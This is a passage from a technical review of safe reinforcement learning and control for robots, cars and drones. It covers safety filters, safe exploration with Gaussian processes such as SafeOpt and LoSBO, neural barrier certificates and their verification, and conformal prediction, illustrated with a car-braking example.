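The main difference is that CBF-RL penalises the policy whenever the filter has to intervene, and PS2-RL doesn't. Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s at 60 metres from the wall, where the barrier filter of the previous section requires braking at 2.5 m/s². If the policy commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter applies the required braking anyway, so without a penalty the policy has no incentive to change. If somebody then removes the filter, the car accelerates towards the wall. With a penalty, the policy learns to command the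 braking itself.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect in a simpler simulation, in which a robot had to cross a room full of obstacles. The table shows how often it reached its goal in 1,000 random rooms.

| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

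A policy trained with a filter but no penalty did worse without the filter than a policy that had never had one. This agrees with the drone result, so the two papers do not really conflict. When no filter ran during deployment, policies trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as those trained with both the penalty and the filter. The filter mainly made training safer and faster. It helped somewhat more when Yang and colleagues disturbed the robot's motion at random. In that test, again with no filter during deployment, the success rate was 91.7 per cent for the combination and 87.6 per cent for the penalty alone.

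The two projects also had different standards of success. Yun and colleagues wanted a proof for a known model, and they counted an episode as unsafe if it had a single violation. Yang and colleagues wanted a robot that behaves well without a filter, because a humanoid has limited computing power and a filter would depend on its noisy estimates of its own position. Their filter simplified the robot to a point whose velocity it could set directly, so even keeping the filter on would not prove that the real robot is safe. They demonstrated the G1 on several obstacles and staircases but did not report how often it failed.

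In the simulated rooms, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1 per cent to 7.3 per cent, even for the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty. For a robot that might bump into a box, a simpler controller may justify that increase. If one collision could kill somebody, the filter has to stay on, and a penalty during training is still useful because it makes the filter intervene less often.

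## Can an agent learn an unknown system without ever failing?

The safety filters in the last two sections need a model of the system, which requires data. Safe exploration means collecting those data without entering the failure set F. No method can guarantee safe exploration without assumptions about the system.

### Why every method must assume something

Suppose a robot faces two identical buttons, one of which will destroy it, and it has tried neither. The robot has the same data whether the fatal button is on the left or the right, so its program must press each button first with the same probability in both cases. If it presses the left button first with probability q, the first press destroys the robot with probability q when the left button is fatal and 1 − q when the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more. The program can avoid the risk by never pressing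 a button, but then it never learns what the buttons do.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a more general result about agents that are certain to perform as well as possible in the long run, whatever environment they are in. Such an agent must try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible to bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction. (The proof excludes environments that can offer near-maximal rewards for ever, because an agent there could stop exploring.)

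Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that no mistake is permanent or that the environment resets after each attempt. Methods for safe exploration usually make some of the following assumptions instead.

| Assumption | What could happen without it | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
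| A known initial safe set | There is no safe way to begin | The car can certainly stop in time from 10 m/s |
| A fallback policy | The system reaches a state with no safe action | A test driver can brake |
| Smoothness | The neighbour of a safe action is fatal | Each extra 1 m/s costs at most 5 metres of margin |
| Bounded error | A measurement is wrong by any amount | Distance readings are within 2 metres of the truth |

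The fallback can be a strong assumption. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) assumes an emergency stop that works in every state and returns the system to its start. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from a wall, has no such stop. The paper's algorithm, MASE, uses the stop as soon as it can no longer find an action that is safe with high probability, and penalises the action that led there. MASE had no violations on Safety Gym tasks, even during training.

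### Gaussian processes

Most of these methods judge untried actions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a few measurements and estimates how far off each prediction may be. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the function's values at x and x′ are related. It is usually large for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones.

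Suppose nobody knows how good the car's brakes are. In each test, the car approaches the wall at speed v and brakes fully from 50 metres away. Let m(v) be the distance left when it stops, with negative values for a crash. In truth m(v) = 50 − v²/10, but the learning program does not have this formula. It starts from a prediction of zero with a standard deviation of 20 metres at every speed, and its kernel gives the values at v and v′ a correlation of

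ρ = exp(−(v − v′)²/2ℓ²)

where the length scale ℓ is 5 m/s. A test at 10 m/s leaves 40 metres. If the measurement is exact, the prediction at any other speed then has a mean of 40ρ and a standard deviation of 20√(1 − ρ²).

| Speed (m/s) | ρ | Predicted margin (m) | Band of two standard deviations (m) | True margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 40 to 40 | 40 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 37 | 22 to 52 | 35.6 |
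| 15 | 0.61 | 24 | −8 to 56 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 5 | −34 to 45 | 10 |

The whole band at 12 m/s is above zero, so that speed looks safe. At 15 m/s the car would also stop in time, but one test is not enough to show it.

With several tests, the same calculation uses matrices. The mean at a point x is k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y, and the variance is k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x). The vector y lists the results, K contains the kernel values between all pairs of tested points, k(x) contains the kernel values between x and the tested points, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise.

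### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt, which searches for the best setting of a system while testing only safe ones. It combines the confidence band with a smoothness constant L, also called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the unknown function can change. If v is a safe speed and l(v) is the lower edge of the band there, another speed v′ is also safe if

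l(v) − L·|v′ − v| ≥ 0

Suppose the car never exceeds 25 m/s in the tests and L is 5 metres per m/s. The first test is at 10 m/s, and because of measurement noise the band runs from 38 to 42 metres. The condition 38 − 5(v′ − 10) ≥ 0 holds up to 17.6 m/s, so the program may now test any speed from 10 m/s to that limit. A test at 17.6 m/s leaves 19 metres. With the same noise, the lower edge there is 17 metres, which raises the limit by 17/5 = 3.4 to 21 m/s. The next test, at 21 m/s, leaves 5.9 metres and raises the limit to 21.8 m/s.

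Further tests bring the limit close to 21.9 m/s but never past it, because the lower edge of the band is zero there. The car can in fact stop from 22.4 m/s, but safe tests can never establish this while its measurements may be wrong by two metres.

SafeOpt chooses its next test from two groups of safe settings: those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. From these, it picks the setting with the most uncertain predicted result. In the original version, a single function measures both quality and safety, such as a patient's comfort during treatment. Berkenkamp (2016) extended the method to several separate constraints. A program could then, for example, search for the fastest approach that leaves enough margin.

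Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every test SafeOpt runs is safe and it finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach through safe tests. It may never reach the best setting overall. For example, if a robot arm works well at low and very high gains but shakes itself apart in between, a SafeOpt search that starts at low gains will stay there.

One test of SafeOpt used recorded data from electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where bad electrode settings are often painful. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable settings, while a standard optimiser soon chose an unsafe one. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied SafeOpt to a drone's controller, starting from safe parameters. Schoellig and colleagues note that this kind of tuning needs only a few tests on the real machine, but it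 suits controllers with few parameters.

### Staying able to return

SafeOpt assumes that the machine starts afresh after each test, but a robot that explores on its own has to return to its starting point by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore defined safety as the ability to return. Their robot may follow an exploration policy only if it can get back there with at least a chosen probability whenever somebody recalls it.

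The robot must also be able to find the way back with the information it has. Suppose the road home is equally likely to lead left or right, and a wrong turn is final. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50 per cent chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Their program instead enforces a stricter condition that it can check by solving two standard planning problems.

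They simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in the entropy (uncertainty) of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

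Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than half as much as it did under even the strictest requirement in the table. A requirement of 100 per cent would have prevented any exploration.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combined a check that the agent could return safely with a confidence band for the safety of each move. On simulated Martian terrain, the method explored over 80 per cent of the area the rover could safely reach. A version that checked each move but not the way back soon reached a place with no safe path onwards.

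### Learning the disturbance bound

Cars and drones have momentum, so whether they can return to a safe state depends on their dynamics. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) combined Gaussian processes with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method that computes the safety value function V. They treat everything the model leaves out as a disturbance w that depends on the state. They fit a Gaussian process to the differences between the observed and predicted motion, which gives a range for w at every state. This range replaces the fixed bound on w when computing V.

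Suppose the designer initially assumes only that the car can brake at 3 m/s² or more. At 20 m/s, the car must start braking 67 metres from the wall. If measurements raise the lower limit to 4.5 m/s², 44 metres are enough, and the safe set grows.

Recalculating V can take minutes, and the band may prove wrong in the meantime. The filter therefore also compares new observations with the band and takes over early if they no longer fit. In an experiment, a small drone learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground without crashing. When the researchers switched on a fan that the drone had never encountered, the filter moved it away from the disturbed air. Without this check, the fan could drive the drone into the ground.

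### Growing a region of stability

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) used a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity from stability theory whose levels enclose safe sets. An earlier method, *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), measured the region in which a fixed controller is stable. The 2017 method also improves the controller while measuring this region.

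They start with a rough physical model, a Gaussian process for its errors and a controller that works close to the point of balance. The program then repeats four steps:

- Improve the controller, using the current model.
- Find the highest level of the Lyapunov function below which the function falls at every step, even if the model is as wrong as the band allows.
- Among the actions that certainly keep the system below that level, try the one whose result is most uncertain.
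- Add the measurement to the model.

A computer can check the second step only on a grid of states. The program therefore requires the function to fall by slightly more than necessary at each grid point, and the smoothness constants guarantee that it also falls between the points.

In simulation, the program learned to balance an upright pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it back upright beyond a certain angle. In the initial model, the pendulum had too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, a small neural network kept the pendulum stable over a much larger region than the initial controller had, and the pendulum never fell during learning. But a pendulum has only two state variables, and the grid makes the method impractical for systems with many more.

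Predictive control avoids the grid by planning only from the present state, but it must then carry the learned model's uncertainty through every step of the plan. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) write in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* that earlier methods either approximated this uncertainty and lost their guarantee, or overestimated it so much that the controller became too cautious. They use a finite number of sampled models and prove that the controller remains safe with high probability. They tested the method on two numerical examples, but not on hardware.

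### When the assumptions are wrong

In the car example, suppose the engineer sets L to 2 instead of 5. After the first test, the lower edge is 38 metres, so every speed up to 25 m/s appears safe, since 38 − 2 × 15 = 8. But at 25 m/s the car needs 62.5 metres to stop and has only 50, so it hits the wall at 11 m/s.

A poor kernel can cause the same crash. With a length scale of 20 m/s instead of 5, the Gaussian process predicts a margin of 30 metres at 25 m/s, with a standard deviation of 13. The lower edge of the band is then 4 metres, so a program that relied on the band alone would allow the test.

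Another weak point is the width of the band, which in theory must contain the whole function at every stage of learning with probability 1 − δ. The formula that Sui and colleagues use has very large constants, so even in the first round, with δ = 1 per cent and a moderate value for the complexity of the kernel, the band extends more than 170 standard deviations on each side. Only the starting point and its closest neighbours would look safe.

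Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, often two, three or four standard deviations. They tested the two-standard-deviation band on randomly generated functions, with the correct kernel. On average, 27 per cent of data sets gave a band that did not contain the whole function. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 of the runs broke the safety limit.

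Newer formulas give much narrower bands that are still valid, but they require an upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of its complexity relative to the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers cannot currently derive this limit from what they know about a machine.

Their alternative, LoSBO, judges safety using only the smoothness constant and a bound on the measurement noise. The car's tests above followed this rule, since each result was uncertain by at most two metres. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose promising tests, but a bad model can only slow the search, not make it unsafe. A variant can handle more parameters because it doesn't need a grid of candidate settings.

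LoSBO still needs a correct L, and a program can't safely estimate L from its own tests, because those tests must already be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. For the car, deriving L is much easier than finding a norm. An engineer who knows that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² can calculate that, at speeds below 25 m/s, the margin shrinks by at most 5 metres for each extra 1 m/s of speed.

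### How small risks add up

Even a correct probability can be misleading if it applies to only one state or one step. In the pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a band of two standard deviations, which gives high confidence for each state separately, but not for all states together. If errors follow a bell curve, the true value at any one state has a 2.3 per cent chance of lying beyond the band on the dangerous side. If the errors at 100 states were independent, there would be a 90 per cent chance of this happening at one or more of them. Errors at neighbouring states are related, so the real figure is lower but hard to calculate. Fisac and colleagues could compute joint probabilities efficiently for only about 25 points at a time, so they also offer a faster check that covers just the current state and gives a weaker guarantee.

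The risk of failure adds up over time. If each step has a probability p of failure, the probability of at least one failure in T steps is at most pT, so a designer can keep it to at most δ by allowing each step a risk of δ/T.

If the machine is to run indefinitely, the risk per step has to keep falling, and fast enough. With a risk of 6δ/(π²t²) at step t, the total never exceeds δ. With a risk of 1/(t + 1), the chance of surviving T steps is

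1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

The chance of avoiding failure is only 1 per cent after 99 steps, even though the average risk per step also tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues note that standard guarantees for learning programs cover only the average risk, while safety requires a limit on the total risk. More data can reduce only the part of the risk that comes from ignorance. If a car's brakes have a constant chance of breaking at each step, the total risk keeps growing however well the program knows the car.

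### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues give the learner a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical program. The learner can ask what the mentor would do, so it never has to try an unknown action itself. They too assume smoothness, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one.

Letting a learner ask a mentor for help does not make it safe in general. There is a proof that, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned when mistakes are harmless, the learner can eventually become almost as safe as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks tends to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the idea to environments where actions have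 permanent effects. Its learner acts alone in familiar states and asks for help in states far from those it has asked about before.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor will be careless too. The mentor must also answer in time. A doctor choosing a treatment can usually do this, but a driver two seconds from a wall may not be able to.

### Failing in simulation instead

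The competing approach is to let the program fail as often as necessary in a simulator. This approach requires no initial safe set or fallback, and it works for much larger systems than a pendulum, such as the running robot Spot. No experiment described here produced a comparable result with cautious exploration.

Training in simulation replaces the other assumptions with one large assumption, that the simulator resembles the real machine wherever a difference could cause a failure. Fisac and colleagues accept that simulation saves training time on the real machine but argue that it does not remove the risk, because small differences between training and use can make a neural network behave incorrectly. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not include.

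Engineers can also make real failures harmless. Fisac and colleagues mention a drone that learned aerobatics inside a safety net, a car that practised skids on an empty track, and a helicopter with a pilot ready to take over. Such handovers to a pilot, however, are a known cause of accidents. If a crash only wastes an experiment, Fiedler and colleagues recommend methods that tolerate a few crashes, since bolder exploration can lead to better controllers.

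Simulation and cautious exploration can also be combined. In the earlier example, the car's worn pads brake at only 4 m/s² instead of the simulated 5. If engineers first test the real car at 10 m/s and brake 50 metres from the wall, it stops 37.5 metres from the wall instead of the predicted 40. Because the readings are accurate to two metres, this 2.5-metre difference shows that the simulator is wrong before anyone tries a dangerous speed.

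## Can neural networks be part of a safety proof?

A neural network doesn't need a grid, so it can approximate a safety value function or a barrier function for systems with far more than six variables. But training fits the network only to sampled states, and a proof has to cover every state.

Researchers use neural networks in three ways. They train a network as a certificate, which another program then checks over every state. They train one to approximate the maximal safe set, along with a fallback policy, and judge the result mainly by tests. They also calculate bounds on everything an already trained policy could do.

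High accuracy alone does not make a network safe to rely on. Suppose a network approximates the car's barrier function p − v²/10 to within 10 centimetres at every state, with an error of 0.1 sin(20p). The error's slope in p reaches −2, while the true function's slope is 1, so at some distances the network's output rises as the car approaches the wall. A filter that used this output would let the car accelerate at the edge of the safe set.

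### A learner and a verifier

The usual way to get a proven network is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as a loop between two programs. A learner trains the network until it meets the conditions for a certificate at sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to its samples and trains again. If the verifier proves there are none, the network is a certificate, regardless of how it was trained.

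The verifier checks that a neural barrier function h is negative throughout the failure set F and that, wherever h ≥ 0, some permitted input satisfies the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Suppose the learner has sampled only speeds below 10 m/s and proposes the two-second rule, h = p − 2v. The car's brakes are too weak to follow this rule at higher speeds. The rule passes at every sample, but the verifier also searches higher speeds and finds a violation at 40 metres and 20 m/s. With this state among its samples, the learner has to propose a more cautious rule, such as h = p − 4v.

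*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the verifier checks whether a neural Lyapunov function decreases at every step from states where its value is below a given level.

The proof depends mainly on the verifier. Solvers such as dReal work with the network's exact formula, which gets slow as the network grows. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network h, its gradient and the dynamics with linear bounds that hold over a small region of states. Suppose the barrier condition requires some quantity to be at least zero. If the bounds place it between 0.3 and 2.1, the condition holds throughout the region. If they are −2 and −0.5, the condition fails throughout the region, and any state there with h ≥ 0 is a counterexample. If they are −0.4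 and 1.2, the verifier splits the region in two and calculates tighter bounds for each half.

On two problems where the network had two layers of 64 units, the method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. But verifying another network with two layers of 64 units took 36 minutes and required 3 million regions, so the difficulty depends on the system as well as the size of the network.

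*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that such loops generally scale poorly with the size of the certificate, the policy and the state. Many verified examples are small. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for a neural controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. A benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) requires a stability proof for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. To simplify the analysis, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small neural network, so a proof applies to that network rather than to the original equations.

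### Certificates for thousands of variables

Most of the search is unnecessary if the system is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any state variable at the next step. In a standard model of motorway traffic, more cars on one stretch now never mean fewer cars anywhere later. The car-and-wall example is also monotone under full braking if the state consists of speed and closeness, −p, because a car that starts closer or faster is never further away or slower later.

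Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this property to check a whole box of states by its corners. Their certificate B is high in unsafe states, and they must show that if B is at most a threshold δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step. Suppose a box contains every state with 10 to 20 cars on each stretch of road. The program simulates one step from the top corner, where every stretch has 20 cars. Every other state in the box leads to a state with no more cars on any stretch than the simulated result. If B is also monotone, it is no higher in those states than in the simulated one, so one simulated step is enough to check the whole box.

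A neural network whose weights are never negative provides a monotone certificate B. If the system is safe, a monotone certificate provably exists, so the search can be restricted to monotone functions without missing a proof of safety. The program needs only a simulator of the system, not its equations. It trains the network until the error at the corners is exactly zero, which proves that the network is a valid certificate.

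The largest system was a power-grid model of 13,659 coupled oscillators, which took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulated steps. A traffic network with 1,000 stretches of road took 9 minutes. On a model of interacting populations, the monotone method needed 10 seconds for 100 variables. A counterexample-guided method succeeded on that model with two variables but had not finished after 12 hours with three.

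These figures do not carry over to most robots. The failure set must contain every state that is higher than a failure state in all variables. That suits traffic jams and drug overdoses, but a drone in a corridor can hit either wall, so moving right takes it away from one and closer to the other. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the traffic and oscillator networks are already monotone. The proof also assumes that the system is monotone, which somebody has to know from its physics.

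### Learning the safety value function

For robots without such a structure, researchers often train a network to approximate the safety value function V. The exact recursion for V is hard to train on because it can have several solutions. Suppose the car is parked 30 metres from the wall. Its best option is to stay there, so the equation becomes V = min{30, V}. Any value up to 30 satisfies this, so training could leave a wrong initial value uncorrected forever.

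The usual remedy is a discounted version, known as the discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ·min{ g(x), max over u, min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }

For the parked car, this equation has only one solution, V = 30. A reinforcement learning program can train its network on recorded steps, using the right-hand side as the target, without knowing f.

Discounting also makes V too optimistic, because later margins count for less. In the toy car example, a car at speed 3 with two free cells ahead cannot avoid a crash, so its true value is −1. Its discounted value is 2(1 − γ) − γ². With γ = 0.9 this is −0.61, which still marks the state as unsafe, but with γ = 0.7 it is +0.11, which wrongly marks it as safe. The discount factor must therefore be close to 1, especially if a crash can become unavoidable long before it happens.

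### Training against an opponent

The equation also contains a worst-case disturbance, which is hard to find when the system has many variables. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second policy to choose the disturbance. Both policies learn from the same network Q(x, u, w), which estimates the smallest margin the system will reach if the controller applies u now and the disturbance is w. The controller is trained to raise Q and the disturbance policy to lower it. The disturbance policy receives the controller's input before it acts, and it learns faster so that it keeps up as the controller improves. It then gets extra training against controllers from many different runs, because the finished filter will produce inputs that the original controller would not.

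The filter applies the input closest to the learned controller's proposal that satisfies

Q(x, u, w) ≥ β(V(x))

where w is the opponent's reply to u, and β specifies how much of the present margin must survive the step. For the exact functions, Oh and colleagues prove that this keeps the system in the maximal safe set Ω* for every β that never exceeds V, because V never falls under the safest input. The filter never has to calculate with the equations of motion, which earlier barrier filters needed.

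The main test was a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with 36 state variables and 12 inputs. The opponent could push its torso at any point and in any direction with up to 50 newtons, and a trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Without a filter, 16 per cent of the 50 trials were safe. A switching filter, which intervened only at the edge of the learned safe set, raised this to 38 per cent, and the new filter raised it to 100 per cent. Because it intervened so late, the switching filter left no margin for errors in the network, and it also switched rapidly back and forth between the two policies.

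Even with 50 safe trials out of 50, the failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The trials also provide little evidence about pushes that the learned opponent never discovered. Oh and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply directly to the trained networks and suggest verifying the networks separately.

### Measuring safety by effort

A safety margin in metres does not show how easily a disturbance could use it up. Suppose one car is heading for the wall at 20 m/s from 44 metres away, and another at 2 m/s from 4.4 metres away. Under full braking, both stop with 4 metres to spare. But a sudden push that adds 1 m/s would make the first car hit the wall, while the second would hit it only if the push added 4.6 m/s.

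*LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) uses this effort as the measure of safety. Its function J(x) is the smallest total disturbance that causes a failure from state x if the system follows a fixed fallback policy. The two cars have J ≈ 1 and J ≈ 4.6. If J(x) is at least some budget D, the fallback is safe against every disturbance whose total stays below D, however strong it is at any one moment. The simplest filter uses the learned controller while J is above D and the fallback otherwise. With D = 2, a car at 20 m/s would have to start braking at 48.4 metres.

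The budget suits brief, strong disturbances, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changes direction, whereas a conventional worst-case analysis would have to assume that the disturbance can stay at its peak the whole time. The budget is less suited to steady disturbances. A slope that reduces the brakes' effect by 0.1 m/s², for example, uses up the budget of D = 2 in 20 seconds, after which the guarantee no longer applies.

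To estimate J, an adversary learns to cause failures with as little effort as possible. The fallback then learns to stay in states where failures require more effort, and the adversary trains again against the new fallback. A single round was enough in all the experiments. In one simulation, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross 12 metres among five agents moving at 0.9 m/s, and an adversary could briefly push the agents towards it. So and colleagues ran each filter setting 200 times. For a given rate of safe runs, the robot reached the far side more often with LEAP-CBF than with hand-designed barrier functions or learned value functions, regardless of the disturbance limit assumed for the value functions. On hardware, a Go2 walked through four waypoints while a small drone turned towards it at random, and LEAP-CBF had the highest safety rate of the filters tested.

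The guarantee holds only for the exact J, and So and colleagues say that their training procedure may not converge to it. The only support for the learned filter is therefore its test scores.

### Bounding what a policy can do

A verifier can also examine a trained policy directly. It starts with a box of possible states and calculates every action the network might output, then every state that might follow.

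Consider a policy with a single neuron, which brakes at max(0, v − 0.4p) m/s², where v is the car's speed and p is its distance from a wall. If the sensors place the car between 44 and 46 metres from the wall, at 19.5 to 20.5 m/s, then v − 0.4p is smallest at the lowest speed and greatest distance (19.5 − 18.4 = 1.1) and largest at the highest speed and shortest distance (20.5 − 17.6 = 2.9). The car therefore brakes at between 1.1 and 2.9 m/s².

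Between 48 and 52 metres, the sum z = v − 0.4p ranges from −1.3 to 1.3, so the neuron may or may not be active. Its output lies between 0 and 1.3, and also between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.65. The two lines preserve the connection between the output and the state, which a plain interval loses. Computing the exact output set is NP-hard for networks of such neurons, so verifiers use slightly larger sets that are quick to compute.

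In a closed loop, a verifier that loses the connection between a controller's input and its output can produce bounds too wide to be useful. Suppose a cruise controller removes half of any speed error at each step, and the error starts between −1 and 1 m/s. After ten steps the real error is at most 0.001 m/s. A verifier that uses plain intervals places the correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s but doesn't keep track of the fact that it opposes the error. It therefore computes bounds of −1.5 and 1.5 m/s for the next error, and after ten steps the bounds reach almost 58 m/s in each direction.

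Enclosing the states in upright boxes widens the sets further. If the dynamics rotate a square of states by 45 degrees, an upright square around the result needs sides 1.41 times as long. Ten such steps make the square 32 times as wide, even if the real set never grows. Many verifiers therefore use zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes whose sides can slope. A zonotope consists of a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so it can rotate without growing.

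*Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a verifier called CLIPPER on 12 standard problems from a 2025 competition. CLIPPER uses upright boxes, so this widening affects it, but the computation needed for its other approximations grows more slowly with the size of the system and network. It solved two of the largest problems in the set, an aircraft with 12 state variables and an attitude controller with six. CORA, a program that uses zonotopes, solved neither.

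### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Training can reduce the widening. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) places a small zonotope around each state during training and passes it through the policy. The training objective combines the usual reward with a penalty on the size of the resulting set of actions. The policy therefore learns to react similarly to similar states, which keeps the verifier's sets small.

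They tested the method on two drone models, a pendulum and a navigation task, with networks of 64 and 32 units. For a given starting state, CORA calculated a lower limit on the return that held for every sensor error up to a chosen size. It could verify policies trained with the method for errors up to nine times as large as for policies trained the standard way. On the navigation task, verification time fell from 423 seconds to 2. Three other programs also verified the new policy, but only one of them could verify the standard one.

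Several rival methods trained policies against simulated attacks on their sensors. These policies withstood the kind of attack used in training, but their proven limits were no better than those of policies with standard training, because an attack tests one sensor error at a time and the verifier has to account for all possible errors.

In one version, the drone that moves up and down withstood the largest errors but reached its target later. The method makes a proof easier to obtain, but each finished policy still needs verification, and Wendl and colleagues note that current tools cannot handle the complex simulated robots common in reinforcement learning. For one of these, a hopping robot, they could show only that the policy did well under attack.

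### Guarantees from test data

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can measure its past errors and allow for them. Conformal prediction uses these measurements to bound the next error with a known probability. Suppose a network predicts how much room the car will have left when it stops, and in 95 of 99 test runs it overestimated this room by at most 3 metres. If the order of the runs carries no information, the next run's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The next overestimate therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being at most 3 metres. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

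The assumption about the order is called exchangeability, and it holds if all the runs come independently from the same conditions. It fails for successive steps of one run, because each state depends on the last. It also fails if a new filter steers the car into states that the test runs seldom reached. The 95 per cent is an average over all conditions, so if 4 per cent of runs take place on wet roads, the network could be wrong on every one of them and still meet that figure.

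Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use a version that does not need exchangeability. At each step, their filter, ACoFi, predicts a lower limit for the next safety value, based on how far the network has overestimated so far. If the value turns out lower, this counts as an error. The filter then adjusts the error rate α_t that it uses to set the limit:

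α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − error)

Here error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, α is the error rate the designer accepts, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers α_t by 0.04 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.01. One error cancels out four correct predictions, which keeps the long-run error rate at 20 per cent. A lower α_t makes the filter more cautious, and if it falls to zero, the filter switches to the learned fallback. If α_t starts at 0.2, the error rate over the first 1,000 steps is within 1.7 percentage points of 20 per cent, however the conditions change.

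This guarantee is limited, and Huriot and colleagues accordingly call it soft. It allows errors at one step in five, and a car at the edge of Ω* can crash after a single wrong decision. An error here means that the network's safety value fell below the predicted limit, not that the car collided. If the network steadily overestimates the safety of a dangerous state, the filter may detect the danger only when the car is already close to the obstacle. The fallback is a learned policy without a proof of its own.

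ACoFi was tested on the Car robot in Safety Gymnasium, which had to reach goals using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is negative, so these figures don't measure collisions either.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 1.2 |
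| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

Adapting the threshold clearly helped, but both filters gave up most of the robot's performance.

### Proofs, statistics and test scores

All these methods go by names that suggest safety guarantees, but the evidence behind them differs in kind.

| Result | Evidence | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier functions checked by Vertovec and colleagues | Proof | The equations of motion |
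| Monotone certificates of Alavi and colleagues | Proof | An accurate simulator and a monotone system |
| Policies of Wendl and colleagues that CORA verified | Proof for a limited time | The equations and a limit on sensor error |
| Conformal prediction for whole runs | Statistics | Exchangeable runs |
| ACoFi | Statistics on the network's own predictions | Enough steps for the average to settle |
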